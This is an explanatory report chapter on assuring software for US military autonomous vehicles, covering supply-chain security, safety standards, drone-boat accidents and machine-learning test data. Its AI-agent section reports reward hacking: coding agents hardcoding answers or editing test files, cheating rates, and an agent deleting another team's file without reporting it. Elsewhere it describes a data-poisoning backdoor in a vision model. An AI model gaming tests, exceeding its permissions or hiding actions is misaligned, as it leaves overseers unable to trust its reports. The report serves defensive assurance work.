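The pipeline starts with scans for programming mistakes that an attacker could exploit. Static analysis reads the code without running it and flags dangerous patterns, such as writing past the end of a block of memory or storing a password in the code. It produces many false alarms and cannot detect a poor design. Dynamic analysis runs the program and attacks it from outside, for example by feeding it millions of damaged map files to see whether one crashes it. This finds real failures, but only in the parts of the program that the test reaches. Random inputs will almost never trigger a backdoor that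 requires a particular 32-digit key.

The map library comes from outside, so the team also needs a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components and their versions. When a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component, became public in December 2021, many organisations did not know which of their systems contained the component. A team with an archive of SBOMs could have searched it for Log4j in minutes. The Department of Defense asks cATO applicants to keep such an archive and explain how they check it against newly published flaws. An SBOM cannot reveal an unpublished flaw, show whether the vehicle ever uses the faulty part of a component, or prove that the listed component is genuine.

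To detect tampering, the pipeline calculates a short fingerprint of the finished image and signs it with a secret key. The vehicle refuses any image whose fingerprint doesn't match the signed one. This stops an attacker who alters the update on a technician's storage drive, but not one who gets in before the signing. In 2020, the American software company SolarWinds signed and shipped updates containing a backdoor that attackers had inserted during the build. A signature also remains valid after someone finds a flaw in the release, so an attacker could roll the vehicle back to a genuine but flawed version. The team therefore needs a list of older releases that the vehicle may still accept, because refusing all of them would prevent the unit from rolling back a bad update.

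Provenance records show which source code went into the image, which machine built it and what steps that machine followed. Two common public schemes are SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) and in-toto. SLSA grades the build process. Build Level 1 requires a provenance record, and Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and protect the signing key from the people who write the build instructions. With in-toto, the project's owner signs a plan that lists each step and who may perform it. Whoever performs a step signs a record of its input and output files, so an installer can confirm that the packager packed the same file the testers approved.

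These records can expose a substituted file or a build on an unauthorised laptop, but they are much weaker against a malicious insider. In the attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool found in many Linux systems, someone spent about two years winning the trust of its volunteer maintainer, became a co-maintainer and put a backdoor in official releases. A record of who made those releases would have shown a legitimate maintainer. An engineer noticed the backdoor in 2024 because logins were taking about half a second too long.

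Reproducible builds offer the best protection against attacks like SolarWinds. Two separate machines build an image from the same source code, and the results must match exactly. If an attacker controls only one machine, the images will differ. But the comparison won't detect malicious source code or a compromised compiler, because both machines will produce the same malicious image. A compromised compiler is hard to rule out for embedded software, because a team may have only one vendor's compiler that supports the vehicle's processor.

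None of this evidence would reveal the danger in the radio feature, because the feature works as its designers intended. To find the danger, the team needs a threat model, which sets out who might attack, how they could get in and what they could do. In an incremental threat model, engineers revise only the parts that a change affects. For release 4.5, they might ask what happens if an enemy captures one vehicle and uses it to send the others a map showing a bridge that doesn't exist. The method misses attacks that nobody imagines. It can also miss a danger that builds up over several small changes, each harmless alone, so the team has to redo the whole model from time to time.

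### Learned models in the supply chain

A learned model is mostly a file of numbers, called weights, which engineers cannot read as they read code. Changing a few weights could make the vehicle ignore certain objects, and a static scan would find nothing wrong. The pipeline can fingerprint and sign the weights, and the vehicle can check them before loading to detect changes made after training. Engineers also have to choose the file format carefully, because files in some common formats can run hidden code when opened.

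Signing a model does not protect against attacks made before it was signed, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data. Suppose the attacker adds a few hundred images of people wearing an orange patch, all labelled as vegetation. The trained model may recognise people normally in every test but miss anyone who wears the patch. Its weights are exactly what the training process produced, so the signature is valid. The attacker may not need access to the team's computers, since the vehicles collect new training images in the field and the attacker can stage scenes for their cameras.

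Dataset provenance is the main defence. The team records where each image came from, who labelled it and which models learned from it. If a source later turns out to be hostile, engineers can remove its images, retrain the model and identify the vehicles that carry the old one. The record can't reveal that a trusted source has been careless or dishonest. It may also have a large gap at the start, because teams often adapt a model that someone else trained on data they have never seen. (Misleading patterns in front of the camera can fool even a clean model, but that is a weakness to look for in testing.)

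### The newer American rules

Four recent measures change who must produce this evidence and who checks it. One is Software Fast Track, which the department launched in 2025 to speed up permission to operate for commercial software it buys. The program relies on SBOMs, outside assessments of the supplier's security and automated review, but government officials still make the final decision on risk.

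The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct followed in September 2025 and arranges security work in five phases, from design to operations. *An Overview of the Department of War's New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, published by Aquia, a company in the field, describes the construct as an effort to enforce automation and continuous monitoring that had been optional in practice. The construct appears to have changed the department's stated direction more than its binding procedures. The Department of War still lists the Risk Management Framework instruction and the 2022 cATO memo in its cybersecurity policy library, and testers still plan around the older framework.

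*Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (DoWM 5000.103, 2026), a Department of War manual in force since February, requires teams independent of the developers to conduct cyber testing before every authorization decision. The testers look for ways to attack a system and measure whether it can prevent, contain and recover from the loss of functions critical to its mission or safety. They should have direct access to real vehicles and aircraft where possible, and programs must budget for equipment that testers may destroy. The manual also covers weak or broken communications, attacks that combine several flaws, and fixes that create new weaknesses.

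The manual lists recurring software releases among the changes that testers should assess for their effect on cyber risk. However, the Department of War qualifies the planning with "as applicable", and a cATO reduces the number of formal authorization decisions that would trigger a test. A program could therefore ship several releases between independent test attacks on the vehicle, relying on automated evidence for those changes.

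*Accelerated Mission Software*, the Department of War instruction that took effect in September 2026, requires all software on the department's networks and systems to have machine-readable evidence of its components, build and security as a condition of operating. The department requires software bills of materials (SBOMs) and provenance records but leaves the exact formats to its chief information officer. Authorizing officials must accept standard evidence from one another's programs to avoid repeating assessments. Periodic independent government tests are still required. The instruction does not apply to research and prototype software until it moves into acquisition or operational use, so developers may assemble much of an experimental vehicle's code before the rules apply.

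The instruction also tightens checks on open-source components. Reviewers must examine who controls a project and distinguish established foundations from individuals or small groups that nobody audits. Such a review could have identified XZ Utils as a risk, though it probably would not have identified the attacker.

Contractors, meanwhile, face less outside scrutiny. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department told contracting officers in September 2026 to remove requirements for third-party assessments of contractors' cybersecurity. Basic security obligations remain. The department objected to the cost, which the Small Business Administration put at $593,800 for each small business that needed an outside assessment. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also argued that compliance gives only a "point in time check", much the same complaint that led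 to the cATO. But the department is removing the outside check without replacing it with continuous monitoring, and pipeline evidence is weaker if nobody independent has checked the networks where suppliers write the code.

### When an AI agent writes both the code and its tests

AI agents can now write a software change and its tests in one session. The Department of War encourages the use of AI but classes the resulting code as "unverified input", which must pass the same kind of review as human-written code. A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Programs must also record the models, versions and important datasets used to generate or test software, and keep that record with the SBOM. This requirement clearly covers a coding assistant, but it is less clear whether it covers the images used to train the vehicle's own camera model.

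Tests are good evidence when they can fail for reasons the programmer did not foresee. An agent that writes both the code and its tests may make the same mistake in each. For example, it might read "stop for people" as "stop for people who are standing", write code that ignores a crawling soldier, and then test only with upright figures, so every test passes. A human programmer could make the same honest mistake, which is why teams often have someone else write the tests.

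Agents may also pass tests by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily write the expected answers into the program or edit the test files. It checked for cheating with a second AI model as judge, with tests hidden from the agent, and with a check for edited files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little, so a team that relies only on hidden tests may miss some cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, describes the same two tricks in modern agents and adds that some agents cheat even when explicitly told not to.

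Gray Swan, a security startup, published cheating rates for leading models in December 2026. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a file another team was using and did not report the deletion.

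Even the lower rates matter in a busy pipeline. If agents made 20 changes a day and cheated on 4.1% of them, the team would receive about four dishonest changes in a five-day week. At 0.8%, it would receive about one every six working days. These figures are illustrative, because Gray Swan's scenarios gave agents an opportunity to cheat, which an ordinary coding task may not, and covered general agent work rather than test-writing. The results are also imprecise, with Faisal reporting a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

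Cheating rates depend heavily on the test, so a program can't treat a published rate as the chance that its own agent's tests are worthless. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's developers, said that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help, but warned that training may teach models to evade monitors.

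To separate testing from coding, a person or a different model can write the tests from the requirement without seeing the code, and the pipeline can stop the coding agent from editing them. Engineers can also plant faults in the code to check whether the tests detect them. *Accelerated Mission Software* requires review of AI-written tests but does not require their author to be different from the code's. Its record of models would at least let a reviewer see when the same model wrote both.

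### Security delays and safe behaviour

Bryon Kroger, a former Air Force officer who helped found the Kessel Run software factory, argues that slow authorization is a security risk because known flaws stay exposed while the fix waits for approval. Suppose someone publishes a flaw in the map library and the team repairs it in three days. With a 90-day review, the vehicles stay vulnerable for 93 days, and attackers can study the public repair to learn what to exploit. The delay may well add more risk than the review removes. Kroger has a commercial interest in this argument because he now runs Rise8, a company that helps government teams obtain continuous authorization, but the reasoning is sound for software that attackers can reach.

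The case for patching quickly is weaker for a vehicle that rarely connects to anything. An attacker may need to reach a maintenance laptop or capture a vehicle, so each day of delay adds less risk than it would on a public website. The patch can also cause harm. An updated map-reading library might read maps correctly but take 50 milliseconds longer, which is enough to make the planner miss its deadline. The update would still pass every security check, and a continuous authority to operate (ATO), like an ordinary one, does not cover safe behaviour.

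Both points can be true of the same release. Kroger's argument is a good reason to remove the wait for a security signature, but it does not justify skipping tests on the hardware bench. If engineers have isolated the map library well enough to show that it cannot delay the planner, they can release the repair quickly. Otherwise, someone must weigh the chance of an attack this month against the chance of a collision.

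American rules only partly combine security and safety. *Accelerated Mission Software* includes software safety among its security and resilience requirements, and cyber testers under the February manual examine whether an attack could disable a safety-critical function such as the brakes. Neither the requirement nor the testing would necessarily reveal a planner fault that sends a vehicle into a river without an attack.

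## Safety analysis for each software release

System safety engineers start from the harm a system could do and work back to the faults that might cause it. The American armed forces follow MIL-STD-882E, a standard that predates their move to frequent releases. A full analysis of a new vehicle can take months, so a team that ships software every few weeks has to decide for each release how much of the analysis to repeat.

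### Hazards, mishaps and the standard in force

A mishap is an event that unintentionally kills or injures someone, or damages property or the environment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, and a causal factor is whatever triggers the hazard. For the uncrewed supply vehicle, hitting a soldier would be a mishap. The hazard would be the vehicle moving towards a person without braking, and a causal factor could be a late message from the obstacle detector.

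Under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), engineers rate the severity of each possible mishap as catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible. A catastrophic mishap involves a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible environmental harm or a loss of at least $10 million. Engineers rate the risk by combining the mishap's severity with its probability.

Much of the standard is optional. If a contract requires it without naming particular tasks, only its definitions and general requirements are mandatory for the supplier. The optional tasks include a hazard analysis for a "system of systems", in which separately built systems work together, and a safety review of proposed engineering changes. A program office that wants either task has to name it in the contract.

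The 2012 edition remains in force with one amendment, the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), which added provisions on civilian harm. In a briefing titled *MIL-STD-882E*, Pentagon safety officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The group could recommend revising the standard, cancelling it or adopting standards from outside government. The department would publish a successor, 882F, only if it approved a revision, and it does not appear to have published one. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement to Air Force safety rules, still cited 882E in May 2026.

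MIL-STD-882E gives engineers little detail on which safeguards suit which level of risk. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes that military programs also use ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard.

### How much work a software function needs

Engineers can estimate how often a brake valve will fail because valves wear out at measurable rates. Software doesn't wear out, but a fault in it produces the same wrong output whenever the conditions that trigger it arise, and nobody knows in advance how often that will be. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, explains that assessments under the standard are therefore based on how much control the software has over the hardware and how severe a mishap could be.

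Engineers begin with a hazard and choose one of five software control categories. They then use a matrix to find the software criticality index, which runs from 1 (most critical) to 5:

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: controls dangerous hardware, and nothing else can step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: controls the hardware, but an independent safeguard has time to step in; or gives a warning that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
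| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant: issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: gives safety information that the operator does not have to act on to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, which is the amount of analysis and testing the function requires. At index 1, the team must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific tests, and index 5 requires no safety work once an engineer has confirmed that the function cannot affect safety. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting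 MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives programs guidance on this work.

A team that does not finish the safety analysis has to record the software's contribution to risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 or low for index 4. An official can still accept that risk.

The matrix distinguishes less well among autonomous systems than among older ones. Almost any function that drives an uncrewed vehicle belongs in category 1 or 2, and if the function could kill someone, the index is 1 for both categories. Adding an independent emergency brake may make the vehicle much safer without reducing the analysis required for the driving software. The index also measures effort rather than results, so a team can complete every task at index 1 and still miss a fault.

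### The same code, now steering

Suppose the army also fits the supply vehicle's obstacle-avoidance function to a crewed truck, as a driver's aid that marks obstacles on a screen and suggests a way around them. The driver watches the road and can ignore the screen, so the function is category 4. A collision could kill someone, so the severity is catastrophic, which for a category 4 function gives an index of 3.

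In release 4.6, an engineer changes one configuration setting so that the truck's steering follows the function's suggestions with nobody in the cab. The function is now category 1, with an index of 1, although its code has not changed. The team must now also analyze the design and code. Until it finishes, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. If the function were still only a driver's aid, unfinished work would have counted as medium.

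The extra work is justified because the same output can now cause different harm. When the function mistook a shadow for a rock, the driver used to glance at the screen and drive on. Now the truck swerves, perhaps into soldiers walking beside it. Every regression test of the function would still pass because its outputs have not changed. More generally, the Department of Defense states in its autonomy guidebook that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety to the people who design, develop and test the system.

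The category can also change without a release. If drivers start using the truck at night with the hatches closed, they may depend on the screen to tell them when to brake. The warning then requires immediate action, which puts the function in category 2 and raises its index to 1. A pipeline cannot detect this because the change is in how soldiers drive.

### Adding safety to the cycle

Marotta, Houston and Steffen (2024), officials at the US Army's Aberdeen Test Center, argue in *The Safe Advantage* that DevSecOps tests safety late or not at all, as DevOps once did with security. Finding safety problems late can delay a program, keep soldiers out of operational tests or restrict how units may use an update. To keep the safety analysis up to date, they propose "DevSecSafOps", which adds safety engineering to the same automated cycle.

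The team first applies MIL-STD-882E to the initial version of the software, to establish a baseline. It then evaluates safety whenever a release adds, modifies, removes or disables a function, or corrects a defect. For each planned release, the developer's software safety engineer answers nine questions. Tools can help with all nine, but most of the answers depend on an engineer:

| Question about the release | What a tool can do | What needs an engineer |
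|---|---|---|
| Does it introduce new hazards? | List changed functions and connections | Work out who could now get hurt, and how |
| Does it introduce new causes of hazards? | Flag changes in timing or data | Connect those changes to hazards |
| Does it introduce new safeguards? | Find safeguards in the requirements | Decide whether they would work |
| Do any safeguards need new checks? | Flag a safeguard that has no test | Decide what test would be convincing |
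| Is the hazard record up to date? | Block a release with missing entries | Check that the entries are right |
| Has the team assigned control categories, criticality indexes and rigor? | Look up the index in the matrix | Choose the category and severity |
| Is there evidence of the required work? | Confirm that the documents exist | Judge their quality |
| Has the team added safety tests? | Run the tests and report failures | Decide whether they cover the hazard |
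| Has anyone reported new problems, and do they affect safety? | Collect and sort the reports | Assess the effect on safety |

Marotta and colleagues focus automation on testing. The team tags every safety-related test, and the safety engineer and others review whether the tagged tests are robust. The tagged set grows with each release. The team cannot automate some tests, such as checking that a remote stop button works across a valley, so it runs these on the whole system. The tags also keep a developer in a hurry from removing a slow test without someone seeing that it was there for safety.

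After release, software collects and reports safety-significant events for analysis. On the supply vehicle, these might include emergency stops and takeovers by a remote operator. The reports can reveal hazards that the engineers did not foresee, but they omit near misses that the vehicle did not detect.

The nine questions are useful because they begin with hazards instead of code. Changes to settings and permitted uses should also start the process, because a pipeline that starts it only when someone edits the function would miss the truck in release 4.6. The 2024 article is a proposal without trial results, so it does not show how many hours the questions take or how many faults they catch.

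### Airworthiness and the cost of a change

Aircraft also need an airworthiness approval, which is an official finding that an aircraft in a particular configuration can fly safely within stated limits. The US military's criteria are in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516, and a new edition appeared on 29 May 2026. According to *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026), a note from the consultancy Dayton Aerospace, the new edition separates the checks that a program must complete before flight testing from those that can wait until operational testing or operations. That should help a team that wants to fly an experimental release early, but the team must still complete the later checks.

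Aircraft programs often apply DO-178C, a 2011 civil aviation standard, to their software. It assigns software to one of five levels according to how a failure could affect the aircraft. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives. Level D has 26, and level E, for software with no effect on safety, has none. Engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must verify much of the work.

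Level A also requires a demanding form of test coverage, in which testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose an autopilot lowers the nose only if the airspeed is low, the aircraft is above a minimum height and the landing gear is up. This decision needs at least four tests: one in which all three conditions hold, and three in which only one condition is false, a different one each time. In general, a decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible combinations. But a flight-control program contains thousands of decisions, and a change to one can invalidate tests, reviews and traces elsewhere.

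Part of the work of approval is the same for a small change as for a large one. As a hypothetical example, if preparing and reviewing the evidence takes 300 hours for any release, two releases a year take 600 hours and a release every fortnight takes 7,800 hours a year. This gives teams an incentive to combine changes, as a slow security review does. Automation can reduce the work of rerunning tests and updating traces, but it helps less with independent review, which is valuable because another person thinks about the problem afresh. Code isolation is a better solution if it lets the team change mission software often without changing the flight controls.

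### Unsafe interactions between working parts

Older methods of hazard analysis usually trace the effects of possible component failures. They work well for a burst pipe or a broken sensor, but they can miss accidents caused by the interaction of two programs that each meet their specifications. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts use it to look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation, whether or not anything has broken. The Department of Defense includes STPA among the test-planning methods in its autonomy guidebook.

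The analysis has four steps, which a drone boat on tow can illustrate:

1. Engineers state what they want to prevent. The loss is an injury to the crew of the towboat, and the hazard is that the drone boat moves under its own power while the rope still joins the two.
2. They draw the control structure: who can command what, and what information each controller receives. An operator ashore can send messages to the drone boat, and its autonomy software can command the engine. The towboat captain can command neither.
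3. They examine each command for ways it could be unsafe. It might be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to continue it for the wrong length of time. Unlocking the autonomy software is unsafe while the boat is on tow.
4. They ask how the unsafe command could come about. The operator might select the wrong message, or the display might not show which mode the boat is in.

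Much of this work carries over from one release to the next. If release 4.6 adds one command to the truck's control structure, the team can start with that command and whatever it affects. But STPA lists scenarios without their probabilities, and the list depends on what the analysts know. They cannot include a rule in another company's software if nobody has told them about it.

### The drone boat on tow

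The tow in that example took place on 23 June 2025 in a harbour in southern California. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the drone boat accelerated past its towboat and capsized it. The towboat's captain was rescued from the water and declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson attributed the accident to an "inadvertent command" that turned on the engine, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent it.

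The fullest account comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). The boat was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, built by BlackSea Technologies and running autonomy software from the defence contractor L3Harris. The test team had put the engine in neutral and turned autonomy off until the boats were well out to sea. An operator on the dock then mistakenly sent a message that disabled the safety lock on the autonomous mode. In that mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was tied to the towboat. It sped away to the end of its rope, then crisscrossed in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized.

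This could have happened without any part failing. The distance rule is sensible at sea, and boats are normally towed out of harbours. L3Harris could have analysed its software without considering towing, and BlackSea could have analysed its boat without knowing about the 80-metre rule. An analysis that covered both companies, the dock and the towboat would probably have exposed the conflict between the rule and towing, if the analysts knew about the rule. It should also have shown that the captain could not stop the boat he was towing.

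This judgement benefits from hindsight. The boat had a safety lock because somebody had foreseen that it might start too soon, but the team apparently had no second barrier if one person sent the wrong message. MIL-STD-882E ranks engineered safeguards above warnings, and warnings above procedures. The Navy's test community later added an engineered safeguard, in the form of a physical button to block accidental commands, and a warning, in the form of a prominent display of each boat's mode. According to L3Harris, the operator did not work for the company, so the accident is a poor test of its software, though it illustrates well a hazard that no single company controlled.

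Some of the accident remains unexplained. After the towboat capsized, the drone boat turned back and advanced on it at speed, which seems inconsistent with a rule to keep its distance. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the accident involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boat's onboard systems and external autonomy software. That claim rests on one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter, but if it is right, the button fixed only part of the problem.

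### The collision in July

A few weeks later, another Navy test off California ended in a collision between a BlackSea boat and one from its rival Saronic. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software problem, the other hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes footage of the moving boat approaching at high speed while the other drifts.

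The same unnamed source gave Reuters the same broad explanation for this accident. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause. Its Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, later paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. The pause does not prove that the company's software caused the collision, and L3Harris defended its product's safety.

An analysis across suppliers was less necessary here, because any company whose boat drives itself should consider what happens when another boat, whoever built it, lies still in its path. A joint analysis could still have addressed the stalled boat. Stopping the engine often looks like the safe response to a fault on a single boat, but a stopped boat is a hazard among fast boats that may not detect it, so somebody needs the authority and the means to halt the others. It is unclear from the public accounts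 whether the Navy had such an arrangement, or whether the moving boat failed to detect the stalled one.

The MIL-STD-882E term "event risk" suits both tests. It means the risk from a hazard in a specified configuration of hardware and software during a particular event, such as a test. When a test on the water involves boats and software from several companies, the event risk assessment has to cover the combination, and a contract can require the system-of-systems analysis to support it.

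### The YFQ-42A's autopilot

The April 2026 crash of the YFQ-42A combat drone has a clearer published cause: the autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss.

The company's president told Aviation Week that its standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties on long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard. Its new autopilot, for an aircraft that turns like a fighter, had flown about 43 sorties. The new autopilot has to limit each command so that it does not overstress the aircraft, and the limits change with speed. Experience with the standard autopilot was therefore weak evidence for the new one, even though the same company made both.

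The fault appears to lie in General Atomics' own autopilot. An analysis of the interface between the autopilot and the outside suppliers' mission software would probably not have found the miscalculation unless the mission software supplied the wrong weight, and the published explanation does not give the source of the figures. An ordinary hazard analysis of the autopilot should have listed a wrong weight or centre of gravity as a possible cause of losing control. It is not public whether General Atomics missed that cause, or listed it and then failed to catch the error in testing.

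The supplier boundary matters more when the aircraft fires a missile and the autopilot has to adjust to the new weight and balance. An STPA team would ask what happens if the launch message reaches the autopilot late, or if it arrives but the missile sticks in the bay. The successful launch in November is good evidence about the normal sequence but not about either of these failures.

After the crash, the Air Force officer in charge of the program, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, defended "failing forward", which means accepting risks in testing to avoid them in operations. Aviation Today (2026) objects that a crash can slow rapid testing when there are only a few costly prototypes. The crash grounded the YFQ-42A, but the Air Force kept flying Anduril's YFQ-44A, so Helfrich could fairly claim that the wider program continued. His argument is strongest when a failure destroys only equipment, as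 it did in the desert. The test in the California harbour put a man in a small boat at the other end of the rope, and that hazard should have been analysed before the tow.

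## Evidence about machine-learned components

A hazard analysis can establish that the uncrewed supply vehicle must recognise a person in time to brake. The vehicle recognises people with a neural network, and the usual software checks reveal little about how the network will behave. Its code mostly multiplies and adds numbers in the same order for every image, and its behaviour depends on the weights that training produced. A reviewer could read all the code, find no mistakes and still not know whether the vehicle will stop for a soldier in a rain cape.

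Code coverage, the share of the code that tests have run, has the same weakness. In an ordinary program, a line that no test has run may hide a fault. Processing a single photograph runs almost every line of a neural network's code, so a team could report nearly full coverage after one test. Some researchers instead count how many of the network's neurons (its internal units) testing activates. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, point out that this can help find unusual inputs but is not strictly analogous to code coverage. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that accuracy and neuron coverage both provide limited evidence about the safety of a whole system. Their argument draws on research seminar discussions rather than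 an experiment, but it holds for the supply vehicle, where an accurate network may still be too slow.

Engineers need evidence about the data, the training, the trained model and the model as installed on the vehicle. They should also review the ordinary code around the model, because an error there, such as swapping the red and blue channels of each image, may make a good model perform badly.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires test plans to allow for the possibility that training twice on the same data produces two different models. A retrained model is therefore a new component even if nobody has changed the code or the data, and the old model's test results do not automatically apply to it.

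### Four datasets and who may see them

The manual covers operational testing, which examines whether a system works in realistic conditions with its intended users. Programs must plan for four datasets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers use it to set the model's weights | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Developers use it to check learning and adjust settings, such as how fast the model learns | Developers and testers |
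| Test | Developers and testers measure what the finished model can and cannot do | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Testers evaluate how the model would perform in operations | Testers, and a "trusted agent" who helps to maintain the data |

The ordinary test set may come from the same population as the training data. If the team collected all its images on the same summer drives, a high score shows only that the model works in summer. The independent set must represent real operations and share no images with the other three sets. It should also include faulty inputs and conditions that are new to the model, such as a cracked lens, snow or tracks in another country for the supply vehicle.

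According to Hawkins and colleagues, testers hide the independent test set from developers to make them deal with a whole class of failures. A team can nearly always find a model that handles one particular image. If developers learned that the vehicle had missed a soldier carrying a ladder, they could add that picture to the training data. The next model would pass the test, but it might still miss two soldiers carrying a stretcher.

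The manual uses the term "test datasets" somewhat inconsistently. In one paragraph developers and testers share these datasets, but in another the testers must withhold them for independent testing. The definitions suggest that the second paragraph refers only to the independent sets, but a program would be wise to specify in its contracts which datasets testers must withhold.

The December 2024 text excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types of AI. The Department of Defense planned to add them once their test procedures had matured. On the supply vehicle, the text would cover the camera model but not a route planner that had learned by trial and error in a simulator. Weapons that use the excluded types must still be tested under Directive 3000.09, even though the text has no procedures for testing them.

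### How a hidden test set wears out

A test set can lose its value even if the developers never see an image in it. Suppose the testers have 1,000 hidden pictures of people, and a model must recognise at least 960 to pass. The developers' models really recognise 95% of people, slightly less than the 96% required. One such model has about an 8% chance of passing by luck. If the developers submit 20 different models, all equally inadequate, the chance that at least one passes is

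1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.81.

A team that submits a model every two weeks will reach 20 submissions in about nine months. By then, officials will probably have an inadequate model with a passing score, even though everyone followed the rules.

This calculation treats lucky results as independent across models. Models with similar training make many of the same mistakes, so the true chance would be lower. Feedback raises the chance. Developers keep a change if the model passes and drop it if the model fails, so over many rounds they select changes that suit those 1,000 pictures, and later scores overstate the model's performance. If the testers also explain that the model failed mostly at dusk, the developers can improve it faster, but the test set also becomes unreliable sooner.

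Fresh data is the most reliable remedy but usually the most expensive, because somebody has to collect and label the new images. The Department of Defense expects the independent test set to grow over time, which helps, but the old images in it are still less useful as evidence because they have been used in earlier tests. Testers should therefore report the score on the new images separately.

Testers can also limit how often developers may submit a model, and report only "pass" or "fail". With four attempts instead of 20, the chance of a lucky pass in the example falls from 81% to 28%. However, developers wait longer and learn less about what to fix. A strict limit is also hard to combine with a pipeline that tests every change. The department wants operational testing to keep pace with model development and to use as much automation as possible. Its manual sets no limit on how often testers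 may use the same test set.

With rotation, the testers divide their 1,000 pictures into, say, five sets of 200. They use one set for a while, then give it to the developers for regression tests and start on the next. Scores from the smaller sets are less precise, with the typical random error rising from about 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, which makes it hard to tell a model that scores 95% from one that scores 96%.

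A sensible compromise is to use the shared test set for everyday work and save the independent set for release decisions. Testers would also need to record each use, because a score from a set's first use is better evidence than the same score from its twentieth.

### From a hazard to an installed model

Hawkins and colleagues describe AMLAS, a method the University of York developed to connect system-level hazards with evidence about a learned component. Each of its six stages ends with a written argument about what the evidence supports, and these arguments become part of the assurance case for the whole vehicle.

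| Stage | Main artefacts, besides the argument | Example for the supply vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | It must recognise a person on the track at 15 metres |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and results of checking them | It must find 99% of people in at least three of five consecutive frames |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; a log of how the team made the data; results of checking it | The images must show people standing, crouching and lying down in every season |
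| 4. Model learning | The model, a development log and internal test results | The log explains why the team chose this network and these settings |
| 5. Model verification | Verification results and a log of how the team obtained them | Independent testers report scores on hidden images |
| 6. Deployment | A log of erroneous behaviour, and integration test results | The vehicle brakes for dummies while its own computer runs the model |

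*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked example for a car's pedestrian emergency brake, puts the total at 34 artefacts.

AMLAS uses different names for the datasets. Its development data includes the Department of Defense's training and validation sets, and its verification data roughly corresponds to the Department's independent test set. For these last two sets, which are hidden, Hawkins and colleagues want the verification team to look for realistic ways to break the model, while the Department wants its data to represent operations. Difficult cases can't show how often the model will fail in ordinary operations, and a representative set may contain very few difficult cases. Testers need both kinds of image and should report the scores separately, because a single average would be hard to interpret.

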